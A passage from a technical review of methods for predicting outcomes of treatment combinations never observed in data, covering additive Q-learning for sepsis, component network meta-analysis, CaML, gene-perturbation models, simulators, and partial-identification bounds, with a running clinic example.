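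These results apply to medicine only as far as the simulator resembles it. In the simulator, ventilation is the only treatment that affects oxygen levels, and antibiotics are the only one that affects heart rate. Blood pressure responds to both antibiotics and vasopressors, so additivity is only partly violated. Tang and colleagues also decided when to stop training using the policies' true results, which no hospital could do. This helped both models, so the comparison is still fair, but the results are better than either would achieve from records alone.

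The same team then studied 19,287 real patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They used five levels of fluids, five of vasopressors, and a reward of 100 for surviving 48 hours. Weighted importance sampling gave the additive policy an estimated value of 91.62 (standard error 2.12). The clinicians' result was 90.29 (standard error 0.51). If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 1.3 has a standard error of about 2.2, so the data don't show that either policy is better. The effective sample size was about 178, out of 2,894 test patients.

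The unfactored policy almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid, while the additive policy did so more often. Clinicians give such volumes to critically ill patients, and guidelines support this. The additive policy's resemblance to accepted practice is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that patients treated under it would live longer.

The experiment also did not test untried combinations, because both models used batch-constrained Q-learning, which stops a policy from choosing treatments rarely recorded for similar patients. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the only evidence for additivity on unseen combinations comes from the simulator.

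### Models that allow interactions

*BraVE* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2024) scores whole combinations, so its model can learn that two treatments work badly together. Scoring millions of combinations one by one would take too long, so *BraVE* arranges them in a tree. The root is no treatment, and each level sets one more treatment. At every node, a neural network estimates the value of stopping there and the best value available along each branch. The search follows the most promising branch until stopping looks at least as good. If each treatment is either given or not, adding one doubles the number of combinations but adds only one level to the search.

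BraVE was tested on a navigation puzzle that involved no patients. Each action is a set of directions to move in at once, and some sets lead into a pit. With 65,536 possible actions and no pits, BraVE scored −8.2 on average and an additive model scored −24.4. When every interior position was a pit, BraVE scored −41.6 and the additive model scored −1,131.4.

The size of the puzzle also mattered. With five pits among 25 positions, BraVE scored −7.5 and the additive model −531.5. When there were 15,625 positions and still five pits, the gap nearly closed, to −12.4 and −18.9, because the additive model was less likely to run into a pit. Similarly, a treatment policy can have a good average result and still recommend a dangerous pair of treatments to a few patients.

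BraVE can't score ABC, because its tree leaves out any combination missing from the data. At the clinic, it would recommend AB. Landers and colleagues acknowledge that unseen combinations remain a challenge.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, relax the assumption that treatment effects add up, without requiring records of every combination. They assume no unmeasured confounding and that each treatment directly changes its own part of the patient's state. The rest of the state and the reward may depend on all those parts together. For example, fluids might change blood volume and vasopressors might change the tightness of the blood vessels, while survival depends on both. An analyst could learn what each treatment does to its own part and, separately, how survival depends on the parts, then combine the two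 to predict survival under a pair of treatments nobody received.

With this method, the positivity requirement applies to patients' states rather than to combinations of treatments. The proofs require that the states a combination would produce can also arise without it, so that the records contain patients in those states. They also require the analyst to have recorded the relevant parts of each patient's state. If two drugs jointly damage the liver and the recorded state has no measure of liver function, the method will miss the damage.

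The algorithm improves one treatment at a time while holding the others fixed. It is certain to find the best combination only if the Q-function is *monotonic*, meaning that a change that improves one treatment's own score also improves the whole combination. Interactions can break this condition. In the clinic with $\theta$ at −20, a search that starts at AC, which cures 56%, stops there because dropping A lowers the cure rate to 46%, dropping C lowers it to 50% and adding B lowers it to 44%. The search never reaches AB, which cures 58%, because that requires dropping C and adding B at once.

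On MIMIC-III, the practical version of the method did better than both the additive model and a model that scored each combination separately, judged by estimated value and effective sample size together. Lee and colleagues divided the doses more finely in stages, from 25 dose pairs to 196. This is a good test of how the method handles sparse data, but the drugs were the same two throughout. The practical version replaces the separate parts of the state with a learned summary of 64 numbers, so the proofs don't cover it.

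### Adding up components across trials

Researchers who combine the results of randomised trials make the same assumption. A *network meta-analysis* pools trials that compared different treatments, so that if one trial compared A with B and another B with C, it can estimate A against C. The standard version treats every combination as a treatment of its own. Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer (2019), in *Network meta-analysis of multicomponent interventions*, describe the *component* version, in which a combination's effect is the sum of its components' effects. For a trial $j$ with two groups of patients,

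$$\text{difference}_j=\sum_k (c_{jk}-c'_{jk})\,\beta_k .$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the effect of component $k$, $c_{jk}$ is 1 if the first group received that component and 0 if not, and $c'_{jk}$ is the same for the second group. Components that both groups received cancel out, so a trial of AB against A estimates the effect of B. For yes-or-no outcomes, the effects are usually added on the log-odds scale. An analyst who suspects that A and B interact can add another component that counts as present in every treatment containing both.

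The component model can even connect trials that have no treatment arm in common. Rücker and colleagues give the example of three trials that compare A with BC, B with AC, and AB with C. With the clinic's effects of 10, 8 and 6 points, the differences would be −4, −8 and +12. The first two add up to −12, which is minus twice the effect of C, so C's effect must be 6 points. The first and third trials then give 10 for A and 8 for B. The model can now predict that ABC beats no treatment by 24 points, although no trial included either. Estimating the three effects takes all three results, so none is left to check the assumption that effects add up.

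Their main example covers 93 trials of treatments for depression. Only one trial, with 34 patients, tested face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) together with an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. The standard analysis estimated an odds ratio of 30.86 for responding to this pair compared with placebo (95% confidence interval 4.94 to 192.81). The additive model multiplied the odds ratios for the therapy (2.31) and the drug (1.69) to get 3.91 (2.32 to 6.59). The lower figure is much easier to believe, and here assuming additivity kept one tiny trial from dominating the ranking.

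For another pair, the additive model gave a more favorable result than the direct evidence. In a trial of 151 people, the response rate for problem-solving therapy plus an SSRI fell between the rates for the two treatments alone. The standard analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.54, with an interval that included no effect. The additive model gave 2.32, which was statistically significant.

### Why tests rarely reject additivity

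Rücker and colleagues propose a test that compares the fit of the additive model with that of the standard model. If the additive model fits much worse, that is evidence against additivity. For the depression trials, the p-value was 0.083, and they concluded that additivity seemed justified.

That conclusion rests on a weak test. Adding an interaction for the problem-solving pair did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.29). The published figures imply that this interaction multiplies the odds by about 0.64, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.5. Any value below 0.70 would make the pair worse than the SSRI alone. The additive model therefore ranks the pair above the SSRI, while the model with an interaction ranks it below, and the test can't show which ranking is right.

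Interactions are hard to detect because each one is a difference between differences. In a trial that assigns equal numbers of patients to neither drug, the first, the second or both, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of each drug's average effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of a given size has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. With three drugs and eight groups, the standard error of the three-way interaction is four times that of an average effect, and the chance of detecting it falls to 11%. For the clinic, an interaction of −6 is enough to cancel ABC's lead over AB. A trial of all eight combinations that could reliably detect an average effect of 6 points from C would usually miss an interaction of that size.

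As Rücker and colleagues point out, additivity can't be tested for a combination missing from the data. The clinic's three pairs fit additivity perfectly, which is mildly encouraging. But in the first study of the kidney "triple whammy", the drugs looked harmless in pairs and harmful when all three were taken together.

### A package assembled from its best parts

*Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the component model to design a treatment. It split CBT programmes into nine components, such as goal setting and homework, and three ways of delivering them. Twelve trials with 1,637 participants had measured fatigue at the end of treatment. The outcome is a score on a fatigue questionnaire, so a negative effect means less fatigue.

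The estimated effect was −8.83 (95% confidence interval −16.92 to −0.74) for goal setting, −6.02 (−11.33 to −0.72) for "third-wave" techniques such as mindfulness, and −4.41 (−8.83 to 0.01) for cognitive restructuring, which means challenging unhelpful thoughts. These add up to −19.26. Wang and colleagues then combined the three with each delivery format. The combination with guided self-help had the largest estimated benefit, at −16.33 (−26.68 to −5.99), which implies that the format itself reduces the benefit by about 3 points.

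Compared with a waiting list or usual care, whole CBT programmes in the same analysis scored −4.81 as individual therapy, −6.89 as guided self-help and −7.47 as group therapy. The assembled package is therefore predicted to work more than twice as well as any of these three formats did in trials.

One reason to doubt this is that the three components were the best performers out of nine, so the winner's curse has probably inflated their estimates, and the sum includes the inflation from all three. Another is that the programmes were very alike, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of their components. Of the 21 groups that received CBT in the reviewed trials, 20 had cognitive restructuring and 19 had behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up rewarding activities. The package leaves out behavioural activation, so at most two of the 21 groups could have received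 a similar package.

Randomisation doesn't remove these problems. It makes the groups within each trial comparable, but nobody assigned components to trials at random, and programmes with goal setting may have differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, list additivity as a limitation, and describe the analysis as exploratory. They also note that earlier component analyses found no strong evidence against additivity, but the tests are weak, so this is only limited reassurance. The package looks like a good candidate for a trial, but −16.33 is a poor guide to what patients should expect from it.

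The analysis is firmer when trials test components separately. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* (Kaczorowski, Donath and colleagues, 2026) included 97 groups of patients, 58 of which received a single component. The combination with the largest estimated benefit was digital and in-person exercise with in-person psychological treatment. Compared with no intervention, it reduced disability by an estimated 22.21 points on a 100-point scale (95% credible interval 10.67 to 34.11). Even the lower end of that interval is well above 4.92 points, the smallest difference that matters to patients, but the interval doesn't account for any interaction that the model leaves out.

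### What pharmacology can contribute

The assumption that effects add up in an untried combination is most convincing when the treatments work through separate mechanisms. Tang and colleagues give the example of chronic heart failure, where doctors combine several classes of drug, each with its own mechanism and additional benefit. If each class still helps patients who already take the others, the combination of all the classes should rank first, even if the benefits don't add up exactly.

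They make a similar argument for sepsis. Fluids return more blood to the heart, while vasopressors make the heart beat more strongly and tighten the blood vessels. But two of the studies they cite found that norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, also increases the filling of the heart, so the mechanisms are not fully separate. Even separate mechanisms don't guarantee that the effects add up. Both treatments raise blood pressure, and once it is back to normal, there is little left for more of either to correct.

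Adding effects is less appropriate for drugs that act on the same target, because it is much like assuming that a double dose works twice as well. Rücker and colleagues discuss this objection and accept the assumption only in the rare cases where there are grounds for it.

Shared toxicity is more dangerous, because each drug may be safe enough alone. The triple whammy is the documented example, although the two studies of it disagree. The benefits of such drugs may add up while their combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms. A model of survival would then need a negative interaction term.

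One drug can also block another's effect. Aspirin prevents clots by permanently disabling an enzyme in platelets. Ibuprofen blocks the same enzyme for a few hours, so if a patient takes it shortly before aspirin, it can keep the aspirin from binding. By the time the ibuprofen wears off, most of the aspirin has left the blood. In records of patients who took only one of the two, both drugs would look useful, and an additive model fitted to those records would not predict that ibuprofen could weaken aspirin's protection in a stroke patient prescribed both.

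Tang and colleagues warn against using their method where an interaction works against the separate effects, and note that many drug interactions are known and predictable. An analyst can build a known interaction into the model. If a pharmacologist expected C to interfere with the other two drugs and set $\theta$ to −8, ABC would score 56% and drop below AB.

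## Can similar drugs and similar patients stand in for missing data?

A clinic with no records of ABC may still find records of a similar combination. Suppose a neighbouring hospital gave patients A and B with D, a drug of the same class as C, and 62% recovered. If C and D are alike enough, this result is a reason to rank ABC above AB, even if the drugs' effects don't add up. But two similar drugs can still differ in a way that matters for the combination. Ibuprofen can keep aspirin from binding to its target, while diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller of the same class, does not appear to. Records of aspirin with diclofenac would therefore be a poor guide to aspirin with ibuprofen.

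### One model for many drugs

*Zero-shot causal learning* (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023) introduces CaML, a method for predicting the effects of drugs that no patient in the training data had taken. CaML describes each drug by a list of numbers derived from a knowledge graph, a database that links drugs to the genes they act on and to other biological information. Drugs with similar links get similar numbers.

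For each drug in the records, CaML collects patients who took it and a sample who did not. It uses the untreated patients to predict how each treated patient would have fared without the drug, then subtracts this prediction from the recorded outcome to get a very noisy estimate of the drug's effect on that patient. For example, if a patient's predicted risk of a side effect was 1%, the estimate is +99 percentage points if they suffered it and −1 if they did not. CaML then trains a single neural network on all the drugs at once to predict these estimates from the drug's numbers $w$ and the patient's characteristics $x$. The network can score a new drug from its numbers, or a pair of drugs from the sum of their numbers.

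This works if one function $\tau(w,x)$ gives the effect of every drug and is continuous in $w$, so that drugs with nearly identical descriptions have nearly identical effects. Consistency, no unmeasured confounding and positivity must also hold for each drug in the training data.

Continuity is a weak assumption when the new combination is far from the old ones. Suppose the clinic's drugs differ only in strength, which is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and that strengths add, so AB has 9 and ABC has 12. In all seven observed groups, the recovery rate is 40% plus 2 points per unit of strength. Extending that line gives 64% for ABC, but a continuous function need not be a straight line. Even if the rate can never change by more than 2 points per unit of strength, the lowest limit the clinic's data allow, the rate for ABC could be anywhere from 52% to 64%. AB's rate is 58%, so ABC could be better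 or worse than AB.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a bound on CaML's average error for new drugs, assuming these drugs come from the same distribution as the training drugs. Applying a model trained on single drugs to pairs violates this assumption, because the sum of two drugs' descriptions may not resemble the description of any single drug. The evidence on pairs therefore comes from their experiment.

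### CaML on insurance claims

The experiment used insurance claims from 30.6 million patients in the United States. Together, they had taken 745 different drugs and 22,883 different pairs of drugs, not counting those that occurred fewer than 500 times. The outcome was pancytopenia, a shortage of all three types of blood cell, within 90 days of starting treatment. It affected fewer than 0.3% of the patients in the data but kills 10% to 20% of those who develop it.

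Nilforoshan and colleagues held out ten drugs known to cause pancytopenia by removing from the training data everyone who had ever taken one. CaML did about as well on these drugs as the best of seven models trained directly on patients who took them. The researchers then tested CaML, trained only on single drugs, on the five most common pairs formed from the ten. One pair was methotrexate and hydroxychloroquine, which doctors often prescribe together for rheumatoid arthritis. This test did not include the other 22,878 pairs.

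The main score, RATE, measures how well a model identifies the patients whom a treatment harms most. The model sorts the patients who took a drug pair by predicted harm and flags those at the top. RATE is the pair's estimated average effect on the flagged patients minus its average effect on everyone who took it. The table also gives the share of all pancytopenia cases that were among the flagged patients.

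| Patients flagged | RATE, CaML | RATE, best model trained on the pairs | Cases found, CaML | Cases found, best model trained on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 20% | 10% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 30% | 19% |
| Top 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 43% | 30% |
| Top 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 51% | 37% |

A RATE of 0.47 means that the pair raised the risk by an estimated 47 percentage points more in the flagged patients than in the average patient who took it. A model with no data on a pair can beat one trained on it because each pair offers few cases to learn from, while CaML can learn from hundreds of other drugs. Only 5,424 patients took pregabalin with fentanyl. If half of them were available for training and 0.3% of those had pancytopenia, a model trained on this pair would have about eight cases.

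The paper describes the RATE estimates for pairs as very noisy. The 0.47 figure has a standard deviation of 0.084 across repeated runs, and the top 0.1% of patients on pregabalin with fentanyl is only about five people. CaML's lead at 1% is more convincing because it is based on ten times as many patients.

However, RATE compares patients on the same treatment, not one treatment with another. If CaML overstated one pair's risk by 20 points for every patient who took it, the patients' order and the score would stay the same, but the pair would drop in any ranking of treatments. Similarly, a model could correctly identify which of the clinic's patients would do worst on ABC without showing whether ABC is better than AB.

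The test data are also observational. The researchers estimated the effect on each treated patient by subtracting a predicted outcome from the recorded one, both to make CaML's training data and to compute RATE. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to people whose illness already threatens their blood counts in ways the claims don't show. The training data and the test data would then both exaggerate the drug's harm, and CaML would score well for reproducing the error. Counting the cases found doesn't solve this, because the count includes cases the drugs did not cause.

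### Borrowing from similar patients

Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar (2024), in *Synthetic Combinations*, use similarities between patients instead. They want to predict each patient's outcome under every combination, which for ten treatments means 1,024 outcomes per patient, from records of only a few. They code each treatment $x_i$ as +1 if given and −1 if not, and write a patient's expected outcome as a sum with one term for every subset $S$ of the treatments:

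$$E[Y]=\sum_{S}\alpha_S\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

Two assumptions restrict the coefficients $\alpha_S$. *Sparsity* means that only a few of a patient's coefficients differ from zero, so most possible interactions are absent. *Low rank* means that every patient's list of coefficients is a weighted sum of a few basic lists. If there are only three types of patient, for example, three lists are enough.

In the clinic example, assuming sparsity can replace the missing data on ABC. Suppose the illness keeps returning and one patient's chances of recovery follow the clinic's table. In this coding, the additive model is $52+5x_A+4x_B+3x_C$, which has four non-zero coefficients. If $\theta$ is −20, all eight coefficients are non-zero. An analyst who assumes that at most four are non-zero must conclude that $\theta$ is 0 and that the patient has a 64% chance of recovery on ABC. If $\theta$ is actually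 −20, that assumption is false and the prediction is 20 points too high.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the coefficients with the lasso, a regression that penalises their total size rather than their number. This makes the clinic's result less certain. The sizes add up to 64 whether $\theta$ is 0 or −20, so the penalty favours neither. If the analyst codes the treatments as 0 and 1 instead, the penalty favours $\theta=0$. The coding has no medical meaning, yet it could decide whether ABC ranks first. The proofs for this step also require a condition on which combinations a patient has received, and records without ABC may not meet it.

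The method starts with *donors*, patients who have received enough different combinations to determine their own coefficients. For example, if a donor's treatments don't interact, the donor's results on AB, on C and on no treatment are enough to predict the result on ABC.

Other patients need fewer records. The algorithm searches for a weighted sum of donors that reproduces the patient's past outcomes, then applies the same weights to the donors' predicted outcomes on ABC. If the patient's past outcomes are halfway between those of two donors, the prediction for ABC is halfway between the donors' predictions. Agarwal and colleagues advise against making predictions for patients whose past outcomes the donors reproduce badly. This precaution is sensible but can only detect a poor match on combinations the patient has received.

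This approach has the advantage of allowing some unmeasured confounding. Doctors may give ABC mainly to patients who respond well to it, for reasons that nobody recorded. The method can account for those reasons indirectly because it estimates how each patient responds from their outcomes on several combinations. The choice of combination may depend on a patient's coefficients, but not on the random variation left over. For example, doctors would break this condition if they added C whenever a patient had a bad month. If the bad month also worsened the outcome, C would look harmful.

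Patients must also have recorded outcomes under several combinations. That might be possible for migraine or high blood pressure, where people often try one regimen after another, but not for survival after sepsis. In the test on real data, which used ratings of sets of films, the method beat both the lasso alone and a standard method that uses only similarities between people. How well it would predict medical outcomes is unknown.

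### Can trials of single drugs show what a pair does?

A trial often changes one drug and leaves patients' other treatments as they are. Combining several such trials doesn't, in general, show what happens when doctors give the drugs together.

Suppose half of all patients take drug A and half take drug B, independently of each other. A trial of A finds that 50% recover with it and 50% without it, and a trial of B finds the same. Both results could occur because neither drug does anything, or because patients recover if they take exactly one of the drugs and never otherwise. Among patients who take both drugs, the recovery rate would be 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

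The example disproves a claim in *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) that such data identify the joint effect of two yes-or-no treatments because there are four equations and four unknowns. The two trials must imply the same overall recovery rate, so one equation follows from the other three, and the joint effect can still vary.

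Garrido Mejia and colleagues' main method does not need this claim. From all the joint effects that fit the data, it selects the one with *maximum entropy*, which adds as little information as possible. In the example, it would choose 50% for every combination. The researchers acknowledge that this is a guess and does not aim to recover the true distribution. If patients take the treatments independently and the data concern one treatment at a time, the guess is equivalent to assuming that the effects add on the log-odds scale. Another method they review gives an unbiased estimate without assuming a particular distribution, but it requires the outcome to be additive.

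Maximum entropy also requires every combination to occur among the patients, so it can't score ABC. It is meant for cases where some patients take A and B together but no dataset records both drugs along with the outcome. It also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the treatments and the outcome.

### Testing predictions on pairs of genes

Predictions about untried combinations are much easier to check in cells than in patients. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, researchers can raise or lower the activity of one gene, or of two at once, and measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can train a model on the results of changing single genes, have it predict the effect of changing a pair, and compare the prediction with the measured result. The experimenters decide which genes to change, so doctors' choices cannot distort the comparison.

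Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models this way in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which learn from large general datasets before researchers adapt them to a task. The data came from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. Each model trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

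All seven models had substantially larger errors than a method that simply added the two genes' separate effects and used no data on pairs. About 4% of the measured responses differed from this sum by more than chance would explain, and no model identified these interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes' combined effect would exceed the sum, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

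Other researchers argue that such comparisons use poor measures of accuracy, as *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* says in its title. *Diversity by Design* (2025) explains one of the problems. If untreated cells differ systematically from all the treated ones, the average response to treatment will correlate with the response to perturbing any particular gene, so a model that always predicts the average scores well. This is a reasonable criticism of comparisons with simple averages, which did about as well as established models across the ten datasets in *Systema*. It applies less to the result on pairs, because adding the separate effects uses measurements of those two genes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out".

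Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, compared a wider range of methods on two datasets of gene pairs. No neural network consistently beat addition. One of them, CPA, had smaller errors than addition on 29 of 44 pairs in one dataset but in only 11 of 75 comparisons in the other. GEARS, a model designed for this task, had a larger overall error than addition in every comparison. Departures from the sum were large in both datasets, but the neural networks' predictions of those departures usually increased the error.

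Gao then looked for warning signs of a bad prediction. For GEARS, the best was the gap between the model's prediction and the sum of the separate effects, which had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the error. Disagreement within an ensemble had a correlation of only 0.35, and one common measure of distance from the training data had a correlation near zero. This supports earlier doubts about using an ensemble to detect ABC, because both genes in each pair appeared in the training data and only the combination was new. The gap was much less useful when Gao measured errors only on the 20 genes that responded most. It would also be misleading for a model that predicted interactions correctly, because a large gap would then reflect a real interaction.

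A newer model, described by Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) in *OCCAM*, does beat addition. They fitted a fairly simple neural network to single-gene experiments and tested it on 111 pairs, after using 20 others to decide when to stop training. To predict a pair, OCCAM applies the first gene's effect to a cell and the second gene's effect to the altered cell, then repeats this in the opposite order and averages the two results. Interactions can arise because the second gene acts on a cell that the first has already changed. This assumes that a gene acts on the altered cell as the model has learned it would act on any cell in that state. Lee, Liu and colleagues used a similar idea for fluids and vasopressors, letting patients' states stand in for missing combinations of treatments.

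OCCAM's predictions matched the measured changes better than the sum of the separate effects did, both for the 36 pairs that Bendidi and colleagues classed as strongly additive and for the 36 they classed as weakly additive. The result for the weakly additive pairs matters more for a combination like ABC, where the question is whether the effects add up.

Overall accuracy is a weak guide to how well a model predicts interactions. In *BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, one model's predicted interactions had a correlation of 0.260 with the measured ones, yet removing the predicted interactions changed the model's overall correlation by only 0.007. A clinic choosing between AB and ABC needs to know how C interacts with A and B, so a high overall score should not reassure it much.

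Experiments on single treatments show how hard it is to find a good stand-in. Nilforoshan and colleagues also tested CaML on cancer cells exposed to new molecules. On the 20 genes that responded most, its mean squared error was 3.78, compared with 3.82 for an earlier method and 4.11 for a baseline that predicts the average. *The Delta Gap* (2026) predicted the effect of an untested gene from the measured effects of genes that a model judged similar, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the true effects. The correlation rose to 0.592 when the researchers used the true effects to choose the similar genes, which shows that much better stand-ins were available but the model could not identify them in advance.

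### Simulated patients

Generative models can simulate as many patients on an untried combination as an analyst wants. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) developed one for intensive care in *medDreamer*, partly to look for treatment policies that go beyond what clinicians have done. For sepsis, they trained it on the records of 21,233 patients. The model learns to summarise a patient's condition as a hidden state and predict how that state changes after each treatment. They then trained a policy in two phases, first on sequences of 50 real steps followed by 10 simulated ones, and then on sequences of 15 simulated steps.

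Simulation does not add information about an untried treatment. A simulator fitted to the clinic's seven groups would need a recovery rate for ABC, and 64% and 44% fit the records equally well. If the simulator uses 64%, simulated patients given ABC will recover at that rate, however many there are, and a policy trained on them will choose ABC over AB. A simulator might do better if its equations came from physiology or if the recorded state captured everything the drugs act through, but those assumptions would come from outside the records.

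Xu and colleagues did not test medDreamer on treatments withheld from training. They evaluated its policy partly by importance sampling, which ignores the policy's choices where no clinician made the same choice. They also estimated mortality by matching the policy's average expected reward to the death rate among recorded patients with similar expected rewards. If the model overestimates how well an untried treatment works, this method makes the policy look safer than it is. The sepsis mortality estimate is also unreliable because it falls outside its own reported 95% interval. The estimate is 14.25%, compared with about 23% for clinicians, and the interval is 14.6% to 17.5%.

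A policy trained only on fully simulated stretches scored as well as the two-phase version on both importance-sampling measures reported. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulated courses of illness are meaningful. But simulating 30 steps in the first phase instead of 10 lowered one score from 0.27 to 0.22, which suggests that the simulations drift away from real patients over time. In a separate check, the simulator reconstructed patients' recorded blood pressure more closely than an earlier model did. Those patients were on treatments their doctors had chosen, so a simulator could pass this check and still be wrong about a combination that nobody received.

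## What can still be concluded about an unsupported combination?

A clinic that doesn't trust additivity, similar drugs or a simulator can still give a range of recovery rates for ABC instead of a single figure. It can also ask about other patients, or a smaller change in prescribing, for which the records have data. Or it can choose treatments by how badly they might turn out, which usually means staying with those it has already tried.

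### Ranges without assumptions

*Partial identification* means deriving the range of values compatible with the data and stated assumptions, instead of one value. Suppose 2% of patients received a combination and 70% of them recovered. The recovery rate if everyone had received it has two parts:

$$E[Y^a]=\Pr[A=a]\,E[Y\mid A=a]+\Pr[A\neq a]\,E[Y^a\mid A\neq a].$$

The first part is 2% of 70%, or 1.4 percentage points. The second part covers the other 98% of patients, whose outcomes on the combination nobody observed. Anywhere from none to all of them could have recovered, so the recovery rate lies between 1.4% and 99.4%.

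This range requires consistency but holds even under unmeasured confounding. If a lottery had picked the 2% of patients who received the combination, the answer would be 70%. The range is 98 points wide because the other 98% did not receive it, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

Ranges of this kind can never show that one combination is worse than another, because the two ranges always overlap or touch. The upper end for the first combination is at least the share of patients who did not receive it. That share includes everyone who received the second combination, and the lower end for the second is at most the share who received it. Any ranking therefore needs a further assumption.

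If the analyst assumes no unmeasured confounding, the only unknown is how unsupported patients would respond to the combination. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) estimate the supported patients' contribution to a policy's value by a standard method, such as importance sampling, and put bounds on the rest. In the version of the clinic example where only patients under 60 received ABC, 62% of them recovered. Suppose patients under 60 make up 60% of all patients. If everyone received ABC, between 37.2% and 77.2% would recover. AB's 58% is inside that range, so either treatment could be better. But if only 20% of the younger patients had recovered on ABC, the range would be 12% to 52%. The clinic could then conclude that giving everyone ABC is worse than giving everyone AB, without knowing how older patients respond to ABC.

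### Narrowing the range with smoothness

Khan and colleagues narrow these ranges by assuming that similar patients have similar average outcomes. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average outcome under the treatment for patients with characteristics $x$, and $d$ the distance between two patients. The assumption, which mathematicians call *Lipschitz continuity*, is that $\mu$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For an unsupported patient at $x$ it implies

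$$\max_j\big[\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big[\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big],$$

where $j$ runs over the supported patients. Each of them sets a limit, and the tightest limits apply. Unsupported patients set no useful limits on one another, because any limit that passes through a second unsupported patient is at least as loose as the direct one. Khan and colleagues use this to replace a large optimisation problem with the simple formula above.

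Suppose recovery on ABC was 62% at every age up to 60, recovery on AB is 58% at every age, and age is the only characteristic that matters. Let $L$ be the most that recovery on ABC can change per year of age, in percentage points. If $L$ is 1, a 75-year-old's chance of recovery on ABC is within 15 points of 62%, so between 47% and 77%, and either combination could rank first. If $L$ is 0.2, the range is 59% to 65% and ABC ranks first. ABC ranks first for a 75-year-old as long as $L$ is below 4/15, or about 0.27.

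For the clinic as a whole, a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the patients over 60 are on average ten years past that age. With $L$ at 1 point per year, their average recovery on ABC would be between 52% and 72%, and the rate for the whole clinic would be between 58% and 66%, a range of 8 points instead of 40. Giving everyone ABC beats giving everyone AB if $L$ is below 1. With $L$ at 0.5, for example, ABC is the better policy for the whole clinic, but the right choice for the 75-year-old is still unknown.

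Khan and colleagues recommend finding the largest $L$ that would still support the conclusion, as done here, instead of fixing $L$ in advance. The data can only set a minimum for $L$, the steepest change among supported patients. In the example, that minimum is zero because recovery is flat up to age 60. Recovery could still fall quickly after 60 if older patients tolerate three drugs badly, and the records of younger patients would not show it.

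With enough data, an analyst can at least detect an $L$ that is too small. Khan and colleagues drew samples from a dataset on yeast proteins. One value of $L$ was compatible with the fitted model in every sample of up to 4,000 records, but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. The ends of a range are also estimates. Even without a smoothness assumption, the range contained the true value, or missed it by no more than a percentage point, in only 75% of samples of 1,000 records, compared with 99% of samples of 10,000. Building confidence intervals around smoothness bounds is still an open problem.

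A second test used visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown news articles at random. Khan and colleagues deleted records to mimic a site that withheld certain articles from users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that would show those articles to some of these users, and compared the results with the full random data. A model's predictions alone overestimated the click rates. A mild smoothness assumption narrowed the range of possible click rates by 73.5% when 16.8% of the data points lacked support, and by 91.5% when 4.3% did. The method worked with five characteristics per user. In a stroke registry with 421 characteristics per patient, most patients would be far from one another, so the range would be wide.

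Assumptions about the direction of an effect can also narrow the range. If recovery on ABC cannot improve with age, the 75-year-old's range with $L$ at 1 shrinks from 47–77% to 47–62%.

Assuming smoothness across patients does not narrow the range for ABC in the original clinic, because no one there received ABC. Narrowing it requires assumptions about the treatments. If adding a drug never hurts, ABC cures at least 58% of patients. If a drug never helps more on top of others than it does alone, ABC cures at most 64%. Under both assumptions, ABC does at least as well as AB. But the first assumption rules out the interference that the clinic is worried about, and without it the range is 0% to 64%.

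### Ranking with ranges

Ranges give a *partial order*, in which only some pairs of combinations can be ranked. Suppose a pharmacologist can justify limiting $\theta$ to between −9 and +2, so that ABC cures between 55% and 66%. ABC then ranks above BC (54%), each single drug and no treatment, but it could rank above or below AC (56%) and AB (58%). Since AB beats AC, only AB and ABC can be the best choice, and the clinic can drop the other six.

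Two policies can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of possible cure rates overlap. Suppose $\theta$ is between −5 and +5 percentage points, and compare giving everyone ABC with giving half the patients ABC and half AB. The first policy cures between 59% and 69% of patients, and the second between 58.5% and 63.5%. These ranges overlap, but both cure rates depend on the same $\theta$. The difference between them is $3+\theta/2$ percentage points, so giving everyone ABC cures at least half a percentage point more patients. An analyst should therefore work out the range of the difference directly.

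### Intervals for a single patient

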